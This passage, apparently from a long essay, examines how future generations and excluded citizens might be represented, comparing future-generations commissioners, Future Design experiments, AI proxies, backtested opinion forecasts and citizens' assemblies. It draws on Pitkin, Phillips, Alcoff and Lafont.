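A person in 2090 will need breathable air whatever her values are, whatever today's government decides about embryos, and whether she is Anna or Ben. The three difficulties that defeat a prediction of her verdict on whether genetic enhancement is wrong therefore don't affect a prediction about this interest. The evidence about the interest is also good, because doctors can already measure what polluted air does to lungs, and lungs will probably work in much the same way in 2090.

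*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of AI representative. A delegate votes as the people it represents would vote, while a trustee acts in their best interests, even against their immediate preferences. Researchers usually judge these systems as delegates, by comparing their output with people's survey answers. Future people can't answer surveys, so an AI system that speaks for them has to be some kind of trustee.

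Interests are safer to predict than verdicts, but people still get them wrong. Oregonians who had never used a wheelchair, for example, overestimated how much worse life would be in one. Some claims about interests also contain verdicts. "Future people have an interest in not being designed by their parents" sounds like the claim about air, but anyone who accepts it has already condemned enhancement. Even an accurate list of interests doesn't settle how much people alive now should give up for them. For example, it doesn't settle whether cleaner air in 2090 justifies higher heating bills this winter.

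Officials could still act on some fairly safe predictions about embryo selection. Whatever people in 2090 think of the practice, they will probably want to know whether it harmed anyone, so clinics should keep records of which embryos they chose and why.

### Officials who speak for future people

Some governments have appointed officials to represent future generations, and they have mostly spoken about interests. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who advises the Welsh government on long-term thinking, has warned of preventable disease, cuts to preventive health care and a crisis in the arts (BBC, *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). Better prevention would benefit both a Welsh child born in 2090 and someone at risk of diabetes now. The claim that the arts are essential is closer to a verdict about what makes a life go well.

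Commissioners can't force public bodies to follow their advice. Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that a committee of the Welsh parliament found that progress under the Act was too slow, public awareness was low, and the Act lacked the power to hold public bodies to account. Four days earlier, the Welsh government was more positive in a written answer to the Senedd (2026). It credited the commissioner with successful reviews and with helping to bring about a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement. Both accounts could be right, since an adviser can persuade some public bodies while others ignore her.

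Hungary's office started with more authority. According to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, the Hungarian parliament voted almost unanimously to create the post in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp to it in May 2008 for six years. CONVERGE, a sustainability research project, reports that he had about 40 staff, and *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes his powers as strong and very specific. But parliament then merged the country's separate ombudsman's offices into one and made Fülöp a deputy, and he resigned in 2012.

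According to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the merged office (AJBH), the deputy kept the power to start or join investigations, propose taking a law to the Constitutional Court, and intervene in court cases about the environment. Hungary's constitution requires the state to preserve farmland, forests and drinking water for future generations, so the interests it protects are again mostly ones that almost anyone would have.

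In both Hungary and Wales, the representative of future people depends on people alive now. Hungary's parliament could weaken the office without any objection from the future people it represented. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* lets Welsh ministers dismiss a commissioner they judge unfit, unable or unwilling to do the job.

### Asking some participants to speak for the future

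Future Design, a method developed by Japanese researchers, is a cheaper alternative to a permanent office. In it, some participants in a discussion speak for a later generation. The researchers tested it in 2014 with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology, in groups of three. The groups made their decisions in sequences of five, with each group representing one generation.

Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to divide the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller left them unchanged. If every group took the smaller sum, each would receive 2,700 yen. If every group took the larger one, the first would receive 3,600 yen, the second 2,700, the third 1,800, and so on.

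In 35 of the 60 groups, one member was told to negotiate for later groups, although her own pay still depended on her group's choice.

| | Groups | Chose the sustainable option |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody spoke for later groups | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| One member of three spoke for later groups | 35 | 21 (60%) |

The representative's own vote doesn't explain the whole difference. In groups with a representative, 54% of the other members ended up supporting the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without one. Ten of the 33 representatives whose final position the researchers could identify preferred the larger sum to the sustainable option. Representatives made no clear difference in groups where all three members had scored as generous on a questionnaire.

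The 60 groups provide weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions would. They formed only 12 chains, and groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen. The students may also have tried to please the professors who instructed them. They had seen members of the "future" groups in the waiting room, whereas people planning for 2090 cannot see the future generations their plans will affect.

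The representatives also did not have to predict anything difficult, because everyone knew that later groups would want more money. The experiment worked by giving someone the job of mentioning this. The result is an encouraging sign that meetings can be made to take future interests seriously, but it provides no evidence that a person or a machine can accurately describe future people's moral views.

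Real uses of Future Design have also dealt mostly with interests. Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design* describes a 2015 exercise in the town of Yahaba, where one group of residents spoke for the current generation and another for a future one as they drew up a plan for the years to 2060. Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues, in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, tried the method with officials who manage a town's water.

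### What an AI proxy would add

An AI system could attend every council meeting in a country, which trained volunteers could not. It could also present evidence that a volunteer would not know, such as a forecast of how long an aquifer will last. Maruyama's *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI* describes a Japanese project with both advantages. A language model plays a virtual future generation, looks up scientific evidence before it answers, and gives participants "emotionally resonant feedback". The project measures how participants' environmental ethics shift during the exchange, not whether the model is right about future people, so a model could do well on this measure by moving participants emotionally, even if it were wrong.

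*Many futures, many voices* (2026), a report by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, describes an experiment in which workshop participants looked through four backpacks supposedly left behind by young Europeans from 2040. They then talked to the owners, who were AI characters based on early signs of real social and technological change. When asked which policies would help these people, participants replied that it is hard to make policy for people whose values are mostly unknown.

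The objects, among them a "sensory limitation visor", led to the richest conversations. Some of the AI characters' answers seemed too specific and left less room for other interpretations. This was a single workshop, described informally by its organizers, but the problem is likely to recur. A language model will answer a question about life in 2040 as fluently as a question about last year, so a listener can't tell from the answer how much evidence supports it.

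When evidence is missing, the model's own tendencies determine the answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models lack the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation valuable, and that they tend to drift toward a baseline view in simulated discussions. It concludes that a simulated democracy differs in kind from a real one and shouldn't be treated as a rough copy. The argument seems especially strong for future people. A digital twin of a living person is at least constrained by an interview, but Nova's opinions come entirely from her designers and the model's training.

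*Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) proposes that AI represent groups that can't speak for themselves, such as future people and wildlife. It separates the right to voice a view from the right to decide. An AI "consultant" can present evidence but not vote, while a "collaborator" can do both. Scheuermann and Aristidou find both roles promising but caution that giving AI a vote raises complex ethical questions.

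For future people, only the first role, consultant, has much support. A consultant can limit itself to their interests, such as the state of the aquifer, and others at the meeting can check its sources. A voting member would have to take a side on embryo selection, and nobody has any evidence about which side future people would take. Someone would also have to decide how many votes it gets. In *Political Representation of Future Generations*, Zwarthoed (2018) asks how many representatives future people should have. They could far outnumber us, so votes in proportion to their numbers would let the AI's operator win every time.

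### Testing a predictor on the past

Nobody can check a forecast about 2090 before then. Rahwan and colleagues admit the same weakness in their own method, which puts volunteers in simulated futures and measures how they react. The world their results are supposed to describe doesn't exist yet and may never exist. Researchers can, however, test a model's forecasts of past periods, which forecasters call *backtesting*. They train the model only on text written before some past date, then compare its forecasts with what people later told pollsters.

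In vitro fertilization (IVF) is an obvious technology to try, because embryo selection depends on it and pollsters have asked about it for over fifty years. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a Harris poll from 1969. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* gives the results of a Gallup poll that began ten days after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* covers twenty years of Australian opinion. In 2024, Gallup asked Americans about 19 practices and found that they considered only birth control more acceptable than IVF. The percentages are quoted in *IVF acceptable only because public isn’t aware of human price tag* by SPUC, a campaign group that opposes abortion.

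| Public and year | Result |
|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | A majority thought producing test-tube babies was against God's will |
| United States, August 1978 | 60% favored IVF and 28% opposed it |
| Australia, 1981 | 77% supported IVF for infertile married couples |
| Australia, 2001 | 86% supported it |
| United States, 2024 | 82% thought IVF morally acceptable, but 43% thought destroying IVF embryos was wrong |

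These polls don't clearly show that people came to accept IVF by getting used to it. Reason reads them as revulsion giving way to approval, and people often tell that story to suggest that the public will get used to "designer babies" too. The Center for Genetics and Society calls this a rewriting of history, because the public approved of IVF as soon as Louise Brown was born. The 1978 poll supports the Center on the timing. The Americans polled hadn't grown up with IVF, so if their minds had changed since 1969, a healthy baby is a likelier cause than long familiarity. The 1969 and 1978 polls also asked different questions, and Gallup's described IVF as a way for couples to have a child they couldn't otherwise have. The rise in Australia fits growing familiarity better, but it was only nine points.

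The 2024 poll also raises the problem that a model could predict broad acceptance of IVF and still be wrong about the destruction of embryos. Views on destruction matter more for embryo selection, because clinics create several embryos and don't use them all. Researchers would have to choose the exact question before running the test, or they could pick whichever one the model got right.

### Models that don't know the future

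The model also has to contain no information about what happened next. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1965 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. Its builders avoided modern software for reading scanned pages because it can insert present-day facts into old documents.

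*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. Models with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930 needed 19% to 42% more bits to encode each byte of the later text, which means they predicted it less well. This is expected if the cutoffs work, though it doesn't rule out a small leak of later text.

Talkie would be a reasonable candidate for the IVF test, since the gap between 1930 and Louise Brown's birth is about as long as the gap between now and 2074. But it is a small model by current standards, so a failure might only show that it was too weak. It also learned from books, newspapers, patents and court cases, whose authors were not a cross-section of the public. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. They used Talkie instead to study people alive now. In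 their experiment, 240 participants talked to either Talkie or a modern model, and those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict moral change more directly. They built models for nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st, and tested whether an AI system that had learned the values of earlier centuries could anticipate those of later ones. A method that only updated to each century's values as they arrived scored best, narrowly ahead of methods that projected the trend forward. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They made the historical models by training Llama 3 on old text, but Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so the models could have retained knowledge of later values. The system also had to match these models' answers, and the models reflected historical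 trends in values rather poorly.

Researchers have had more success over short periods. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that models trained on past surveys could predict answers in survey waves outside their training data, but it leaves open whether the models capture changes in opinion over time.

### What a successful backtest would show

Suppose a model limited to text from before 1965 predicted the polls on IVF almost exactly. This would be surprising and useful evidence that writing from the time contained clues about where opinion was heading, and that a model could find them. But a program that always predicted growing acceptance would also pass, so researchers would need to include technologies that the public went on resisting. A good example is genetically modified food, which many people still reject absolutely some thirty years after it reached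 the market, as Rahwan and colleagues note.

Researchers would also need to test the program on many technologies. A program that guessed at random whether the public would accept or reject each of ten technologies would get at least eight right about one time in 18. Few technologies have good polls from both before and long after their introduction, so even an excellent record might rest on a small sample. The researchers would also know how each technology turned out when they chose the examples, and could favor the predictable ones without meaning to.

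The hardest problem, which even a perfect record would not solve, is that a backtest can check a forecast only for the policy a country actually chose. The Americans who answered Gallup in 2024 live in a country that permitted IVF, and some of them exist because of it. Nobody can poll the Americans who would have lived in a country that banned IVF in 1978. A government deciding whether to permit embryo selection needs forecasts for both permitting and banning it.

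An accurate forecast also wouldn't settle whether the government should follow it. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022) sets out eight answers to the question of what future moral change means for people now, and endorses none of them. If officials learned that people in 2090 would approve of selecting children for obedience, they might take it as a reason either to permit the practice or to prevent that future.

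### Whether human proxies are any better

Defenders of AI proxies can reply that nobody checks human proxies either. Sophie Howe, the first Welsh commissioner, acknowledges this in BBC's *Do people yet to be born have climate change rights?* (2023), joking that the unborn "don't talk to me very often". Nobody has tested whether she was right about them, or whether the people of Yahaba spoke accurately for the residents of 2060. Anyone who rules out Nova because it is untested should, it seems, rule out Howe too.

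The reply refutes the claim that human proxies predict future people's verdicts more accurately. But these offices are usually defended on grounds other than accuracy. When governments negotiating at the UN wondered how anyone could represent people who don't exist, the United Nations University answered that the official acts as a trustee. A trustee raises concerns about the long-term effects of today's decisions and doesn't have to portray an imaginary population accurately. On this view, Howe needed to know about diabetes and budgets, and an AI system could do some of the same work.

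Human proxies do have the advantage that listeners know they are hearing an opinion. When a commissioner says that future people would oppose embryo selection, listeners can ask for her reasons and allow for her politics. If an operator reports that 71% of 10,000 simulated citizens of 2090 oppose it, the number looks like a measurement, although the answers all come from one model and share its errors. An AI proxy that presented only sourced claims about future people's interests, without percentages, would avoid most of this problem. It would also leave the verdict on embryo selection to people alive now, who would be accountable for it.

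## Whether being predicted counts as taking part

Suppose engineers fixed every error in a model that predicts living people's views. Marta cleans offices at night and has never been to a public hearing. The health ministry's model correctly predicts that she would permit embryo selection only against serious disease. The ministry has promised to follow the majority of predicted answers, and hers counts as much as anyone else's. She is correctly represented and has a kind of influence, though she doesn't know it. Critics who think she is still missing something can't object that the prediction is inaccurate.

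### Resembling, authorizing and answering

Most discussions of what it means to represent someone start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four views of representation that Pitkin distinguished, each of which asks something different about a representative:

- *Descriptive*: does she resemble the people she represents?
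- *Substantive*: do the policies she advances serve them?
- *Symbolic*: do they accept her as standing for them?
- *Formalistic*: how did she get the position (authorization), and what can they do if they dislike how she uses it (accountability)?

An accurate predictor matches the public's views more closely than any parliament has, but matching people's views doesn't give anyone the authority to act for them. If an election official filled in a voter's ballot exactly as the voter would have, most people would still call it fraud.

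Defenders of prediction could look to parliament for authorization. It might pass a law adopting the predictor, and Marta can vote in parliamentary elections. That law would authorize the ministry to use the model, much as voters indirectly authorize a central bank to set interest rates. But she would have taken part only in choosing the parliament, not in deciding about embryos. Authorization can also be informal. Townsend and Lupin describe spokespeople who gain it by taking on the role without anyone objecting. In those cases the group comes to recognize and accept the spokesperson, but Marta's silence can't count as accepting something she has never heard of.

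Accountability is harder still. Pitkin saw a tension between accountability and resemblance, since people can answer for what they do but hardly for what they are like. An operator could take advantage of this. If Marta's neighbor complained about the new law, the ministry could reply that it had only reported what the public thinks, without having to defend the law on its merits.

The best defense of the predictor draws on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who argues that voters have less need to monitor and punish a representative who already wants what they want. By that reasoning, Marta would have little need for the power to punish a system that always gives her own answer. But in Mansbridge's account, the voters select the representative, who still owes them an explanation of her decisions, and ideally each side questions the other to find out whether they still agree. The ministry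 selected this predictor, and Marta has no way to question it. The ministry can cancel the developer's contract and a court can fine the developer, but neither has to act on Marta's behalf.

### The case for presence

The political theorist Anne Phillips contrasts two ideas of fair representation. In a "politics of ideas", an assembly is fair if it contains the public's opinions in the right proportions. In a "politics of presence", it must also contain members of the groups that make up the public. A predicted verdict takes the first idea to its limit, since it has all the opinions and none of the people. Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, argues for presence roughly as follows:

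1. If representatives only carried out a program that voters had already approved, it would hardly matter who the representatives were.
2. But voters also want them to use their own judgment, for example by criticizing their party or persuading the public to take a broader view.
3. Judgment depends on knowledge, and people's knowledge depends partly on how they have lived.
4. So if most representatives come from one social group, their decisions will be skewed.
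5. Well-informed outsiders are an especially poor substitute for a group with a history of exclusion, and relying on them is paternalistic.
6. So fair representation requires members of excluded groups to be among the decision-makers.

Phillips finds it plausible that an expert on agriculture could represent farmers' interests, but much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. On this view, a perspective belongs to someone looking from a particular position.

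The first step creates a problem for critics of prediction. When the ministry asks a fixed question and adds up accurate answers, nobody has to exercise judgment, and Phillips thinks identity hardly matters in such cases. Her argument does apply to the decisions surrounding the question, such as which diseases are serious, what clinics may tell parents, and what to do about a new test the question didn't mention. Engineers and officials would make those decisions, so it matters whether any of them has a genetic condition or has ever cleaned offices at night. The ministry could hire more people with such experience, but Marta would still have no part in the decisions.

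Neuman offers a different reason to think nobody from these groups needs to be present. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or talents, which real people find very hard to do. A language model has no class or race to set aside, and it has been trained on descriptions of many. Neuman suggests that it might therefore be more impartial than a person can be, but acknowledges that a model loses nothing when taxes rise or jobs disappear. On Phillips's argument, this may matter because a person who will have to live under a rule has a reason to notice when it is going wrong and to keep complaining.

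Presence does not guarantee accountability either, as Phillips admits. In Britain's 1997 election, the share of women in parliament rose from just over 9% to just over 18%, mainly because the Labour Party had taken steps to select more of them. The new government then decided to end special benefits for single parents, the first major issue on which the extra women might have made a difference. But they had stood as Labour candidates and had no mandate from women to oppose their party. A group can win more seats without anything else changing. Marta might have little more control over a former cleaner in parliament than over the ministry's model.

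According to the abstract of *The politics of presence revisited* (Phillips and Asenbaum, 2023), Phillips still thinks it necessary for representatives to resemble the represented, though she grants that identities overlap and change. Some of her reasons do not concern outcomes. She thinks that a society in which a minority monopolizes political positions is not egalitarian. The ministry's predictions, however accurate, do not change who holds those positions.

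### Speaking for people who did not ask

After Manuel Noriega annulled Panama's 1989 election, President George H. W. Bush announced that Panamanians wanted democracy and wanted Noriega out, and he went on to plan an invasion. Alcoff (1991) uses this as an opening example in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*. Bush may well have been right about what most Panamanians thought of Noriega, but he spoke for them as the president of a much more powerful country, and his speech prepared the way for a war they had not voted for.

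Alcoff argues from two premises. The first is that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and whether listeners believe them. The second is that some positions are connected to oppression, so when privileged people speak for others, they often strengthen that oppression, whatever they intend. Alcoff does not claim that a speaker's position determines whether she is right.

Both premises also apply to accurate predictions. Suppose 61% of people with a genetic condition favor permitting selection against it. Readers might take this figure as a request for more choice if those people's own organization published it, but as permission to stop worrying about them if an association of fertility clinics did.

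But Alcoff rejects the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves. In her view, silence leaves the dominant voices in charge and abandons people who need an ally. Rigoberta Menchú, a Quiché woman from Guatemala, spoke abroad for all of the country's Indigenous communities, though their languages and customs differed from hers. Her account of the massacres there raised money and put pressure on the governments responsible. Menchú had learned Spanish so that the Quiché would not have to depend on outsiders to describe their situation. The government and landowners had often paid translators to mistranslate what the Quiché said.

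Alcoff proposes that people about to speak for others question the urge to do so, examine how their own position affects what they say, stay open to criticism, and consider what their words are likely to do. The last check is the most important. A predicted verdict might pass it by putting Marta's view in front of officials who would otherwise hear only from clinics, or fail it by persuading them to cancel the hearings. An accurate prediction could do either, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether publishing it would help her.

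Alcoff also gives a reason to doubt that a perfectly accurate predictor is possible. She holds that describing what someone wants always involves interpretation, even when the speaker has permission, as her partner did when she asked him to speak for her in the delivery room. If Marta has never thought about embryo scoring, she may have no verdict for the model to match until somebody asks her about it in particular words. Publishing predictions could also change the views they describe. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes a similar problem with politicians, since if they shape what voters want, nobody can use those wants as an independent standard for judging them. If the ministry announces that most night-shift workers favor selection, some of them may adopt that view, and a later survey will make the model look more accurate than it was.

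### Deferring to a mirror

The philosopher Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) was not written about AI. Its targets include proposals to give binding power to citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. These proposals resemble prediction in an important way, because a small body that mirrors the public would decide on everyone's behalf. Lafont's argument against them goes roughly like this:

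1. In a democracy, citizens must be able to see the laws they live under as their own, or at least to demand reasons for those laws and contest them.
2. An assembly chosen by lot mirrors the public when it first meets.
3. Its members then hear evidence and argue, and many change their minds, which is the purpose of the exercise.
4. By the end they no longer mirror the public, which has not heard the evidence or the arguments.
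5. So a citizen outside the assembly can't assume that she would agree with its majority. For all she knows, she would have sided with its minority.
6. If she must obey the assembly anyway and has no control over it, she is deferring to it blindly.

Not all deference is blind in this sense. A voter who leaves the details to her member of parliament can still follow what the member does and vote for someone else. Lafont also supports assemblies that advise the government or start a public debate, but she objects to letting them replace that debate.

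Her fourth step applies to a prediction of opinion after discussion. In the invented country of 100 people, a hearing would have turned 15 supporters of selection into opponents. If the government bans selection based on that forecast, the actual 15 will live under a ban they still oppose, because only their simulated counterparts have heard the case for it. Lafont also thinks such shortcuts tend to fail in practice, because laws work poorly when citizens' attitudes have not kept up with them.

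The argument is weaker against a prediction of present opinion, because there is no gap between the simulated people and the real ones. It also needs some revision if the model predicts the views of individuals. Marta could then learn what she herself would conclude, whereas a citizens' assembly shows her only what a group of strangers concluded. The worry in the fifth step disappears if she has reason to believe the model. She could test it on questions where she already knows her own answer, but she could check its prediction of what she would think after a week of discussion only by spending a week in discussion. Until then she is deferring to the ministry's assurance that its model works, and she has no more control over the model than over an assembly.

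### Changing your own mind and other people's

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) also set aside accuracy and ask whether having language models stand in for voters would be a good idea if it worked. They first concede that politicians often represent their voters badly and that an AI system could probably follow each voter's preferences more faithfully, so they think the experiment is worth running.

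They then identify two faults. The first is that these systems extrapolate from a person's answers to an initial survey, which treats her preferences as fixed. Designers could correct that by going back to her in several rounds. The second, more serious fault is that the systems give people no chance to change their views by dealing directly with those who disagree. Lazar and Manuali value such direct exchanges both for their results and for their own sake. When someone comes to see a question from an opponent's side and adjusts her view, the two are governing themselves together in a way that they are not if a program works out the compromise.

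The loss is greater because people in a discussion also influence others. In the country of 100 people, permission wins by 60 votes to 40. A speaker who changed 11 minds would reverse the result, to 49 against 51. A single predicted vote could do that only if the rest were almost exactly tied. A perfect simulation of the discussion would include her speech and its effect on the 11, so the verdict could be the same. But she would not have persuaded anybody, and her neighbors would not know that she would have convinced them.

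Hardly anyone changes 11 minds at a hearing, and people who get interrupted or ignored may change none. So Marta would lose a chance to change minds, not a power she now exercises. That chance might still matter a lot to someone in a small minority, who can win only by persuading people outside it.

Lazar and Manuali raise a related problem about losing. People can accept defeat in a majority vote partly because they understand how it works and can see that it was fair, but nobody can inspect a large language model in that way. An operator could reduce the problem by using the model only to predict individual votes and then counting them by majority rule. Marta could check her own predicted vote but not anyone else's, as with a secret ballot. In an election, though, the ballots come from the voters, and rival parties can watch them go into the box and watch the count, whereas here the model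 produces every ballot.

They also doubt that a contest among AI stand-ins would be as well informed as one among people. Political opponents have a reason to look for facts that the other side would rather keep hidden, and someone active in public life may propose something that nobody's existing preferences would have suggested.

### What patients added to a rule about kidneys

The redesign of the American system for allocating donated kidneys illustrates that last point. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) summarize the case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, drawing on David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022). They write that the system of the early 2000s considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would likely add. Both criteria sound reasonable, but people objected to them. They questioned whether the system discriminated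 against older people who had stayed healthy, took account of urgency, and treated demographic groups fairly. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

If officials had instead asked an accurate predictor at the start whether the public wanted kidneys to go to the patients who would gain the most years of life, it might have predicted a comfortable majority in favor. That would have answered the officials' own question, but the objectors' point was that the question left out things that mattered. Nobody could have predicted the public's view of the ten-variable rule, because nobody had written it yet.

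These objections are not hard to think of, so the patients may have contributed less through the ideas themselves than through pressure to act on them. Any current language model asked for problems with the old criteria would probably mention age, but it would also list thirty other problems, and officials could ignore the list. In Robinson's account, doctors and scientists dominated the early debate and then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who kept coming back. The compromise these groups reached did not fully satisfy everyone.

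This single case can't show how much of the change came from patients and how much from doctors or lawyers. It's also unclear how typical the patients who spoke were, and the sickest presumably found it hardest to attend. The process was also extremely slow. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind and are interested in using AI to speed up deliberation, say it took 20 years, though another account puts the debate at about ten. People died waiting for kidneys during that time, so a faster process would have been very valuable even if fewer objections had been heard.

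Most participation achieves much less than this. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings and did not let them make the important design decisions. Some used stand-ins for the participants, including algorithms. Critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only choose among options the designers have already fixed. If a ministry would offer Marta only that, she loses little when a model chooses for her.

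### Compared with what Marta has now

Defenders of prediction can argue more generally that people who never attend hearings already have others decide for them. Marta did not authorize the retired engineers who speak at the town hall, she can't vote them out, and their views are much further from hers than the model's prediction is. If the lack of authorization and accountability is an objection to prediction, it is also an objection to the hearing.

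This is a good reply to anyone who holds up the average hearing as the alternative. An official who has an accurate prediction of Marta's view is better informed than one who has only the minutes, but that doesn't mean she took part. Although she doesn't attend hearings now, she could attend the next one, and the officials who hold it usually answer to politicians she can vote against. Prediction need not take either option away, but if it leads officials to stop holding hearings, she won't be able to attend one when she wants to.

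Another reply is that excluded people may care more about a good outcome than about taking part. Most people who gained Medicaid under Oregon's plan had no part in ranking the treatments, and it seems unlikely that many would have given up the insurance for an invitation to a meeting. A theorist who insisted that participation mattered more would be putting her own values ahead of theirs, which is also a kind of paternalism.

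That seems partly right, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good outcome, especially for a minority that is repeatedly outvoted. People also want a say partly to protect themselves against later decisions. The Oregonians who gained coverage couldn't be sure that the list would keep suiting them, and a patient whose treatment falls below the funding line next year will want some way to fight the decision. Someone should also ask excluded people whether they would rather have a good outcome than a say. A predictor could estimate their answer, but then the case for relying on the predictor would rest on its own prediction.

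The most promising reply is that people could be allowed to correct the predictions made about them. The ministry could write to Marta, show her the answer it proposes to count and let her change it. If she reads the letter and leaves the answer alone, her silence starts to look like authorization. If she can also withdraw altogether, she regains one of the powers that a human participant has. But many people ignore official letters, and somebody who has learned to distrust the ministry may throw this one away unopened. Correcting her answer also would not let Marta change the question or argue with anybody. If she checked and amended her predicted vote, she would have taken part in roughly the way that a postal voter does, but if she never saw the letter, she would not have taken part.

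### What people say they want from AI

Several of these arguments depend on what people would accept, so their own views are relevant. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy, though not everyone answered every question.

| Statement or choice | Share who agreed or chose it |
|---|---|
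| An AI should decide community matters on my behalf | 3.7% |
| Another human should decide them on my behalf | 8.4% |
| An AI should help me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
| I would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
| I would be comfortable with an AI representing my arguments | 26.6% |
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |

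The number of people who thought AI could decide better than their representatives was almost ten times the number who wanted it to decide for them. So at least about nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better must have preferred some other arrangement. The comparison is rough because the two questions concerned somewhat different decisions, but it suggests that most people who expect good decisions from an AI don't think this is enough reason to hand decisions over to it.

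In another question, respondents were told to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, which is close to assuming a perfect predictor. Of these respondents, 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said that it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because they are the ones who have to live with them.

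Fewer than one in ten people wanted another human to decide for them, so they were not simply hostile to AI. They seem to want to decide for themselves, though many doubt that it does any good. Asked what stops them from having a say in their community, 48.7% picked the answer that their view would not change anything. This gives some support to both sides, since it suggests that people want influence and would get little from a seat without it, but also that they still want a say. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. The true effect is probably smaller, because people often say they will attend things and then don't.

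The survey also didn't describe a predicted verdict. "An AI deciding on my behalf" could mean a machine that imposes its own judgment, and some people who rejected that might accept a system that only counted what they would say.

The sample is a bigger problem. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and says its results do not represent any country. Everyone needed reliable internet access, 67% were under 35, and the group was unusually urban and comfortable with technology. Older people, rural people and people who are rarely online were largely missing, and many of them are also missing from hearings. They might be warier of AI than the participants were. But people who sign up to give their opinions probably care more than most about having a say, and someone who has always avoided meetings might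 be glad to have an AI take her place. To find out, researchers would have to ask people like Marta in person, at a time that fits around their work and sleep.

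## Choosing between repair, prediction and a combination

An official who accepts that hearings leave people out has more choices than holding another hearing or handing the question to a model. The table lists five options, starting with the one that replaces people least.

| Option | Whom it adds | How it fails | How the failure would show | Who can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection with quotas, payment and support | Some people who would never volunteer for a hearing | Most people still decline, and those who accept may be unusual | Members' opening votes differ from a survey of the public | Members, and auditors who check the draw |
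| A prediction used as an alarm | Nobody, until officials act on it | The model shares the attendees' bias, so no alarm sounds | Surveys in cases where there was no alarm | Anyone, if officials publish the prediction and the threshold |
| A tool that voices missing views | Nobody, though it adds arguments | It produces stereotypes, or officials use it instead of inviting people | The people it portrays reject its arguments | Participants in the room |
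| AI delegates | People with time for an interview but not for meetings | Delegates give the model's opinions, not the user's | Users' corrections, if users check | Each user, for her own delegate |
| Acting on the prediction alone | Everyone, on paper | Errors about groups become policy | Protests after the decision | Courts and legislators |

### Random selection with help to attend

Organizers of citizens' assemblies usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw a panel from those who volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more often than others. Organizers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

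Suppose a third of a country's adults are graduates, and the organizers invite 9,000 people. If 6% of graduates and 2% of everyone else accept, the volunteers are 180 graduates and 120 others. A panel of 30 that matches the country needs 10 graduates and 20 others. A graduate who volunteers has a 6% chance of a seat (10 ÷ 180), and a volunteer without a degree has a 17% chance (20 ÷ 120). Among everyone invited, though, the chances are equal, since one in 300 from each group gets a seat. But the 20 members without degrees still speak for a group in which 98% of those invited declined.

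Real acceptance rates are often this low. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* puts the initial response to most invitations well below 10%. DemocracySpot's *New publication* reports a much higher rate for Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit, where 1,155 of the 5,000 people contacted (23%) agreed to enter the pool. It suggests that only very controversial topics attract so many.

Only 3% of the people invited to three Belgian panels held between 2011 and 2014 responded positively. Equality by Lot's *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017) summarizes interviews with 34 of those invited. Some put their private lives first, and others thought they weren't qualified to take part. Payment and childcare may help the first group but probably won't persuade the second.

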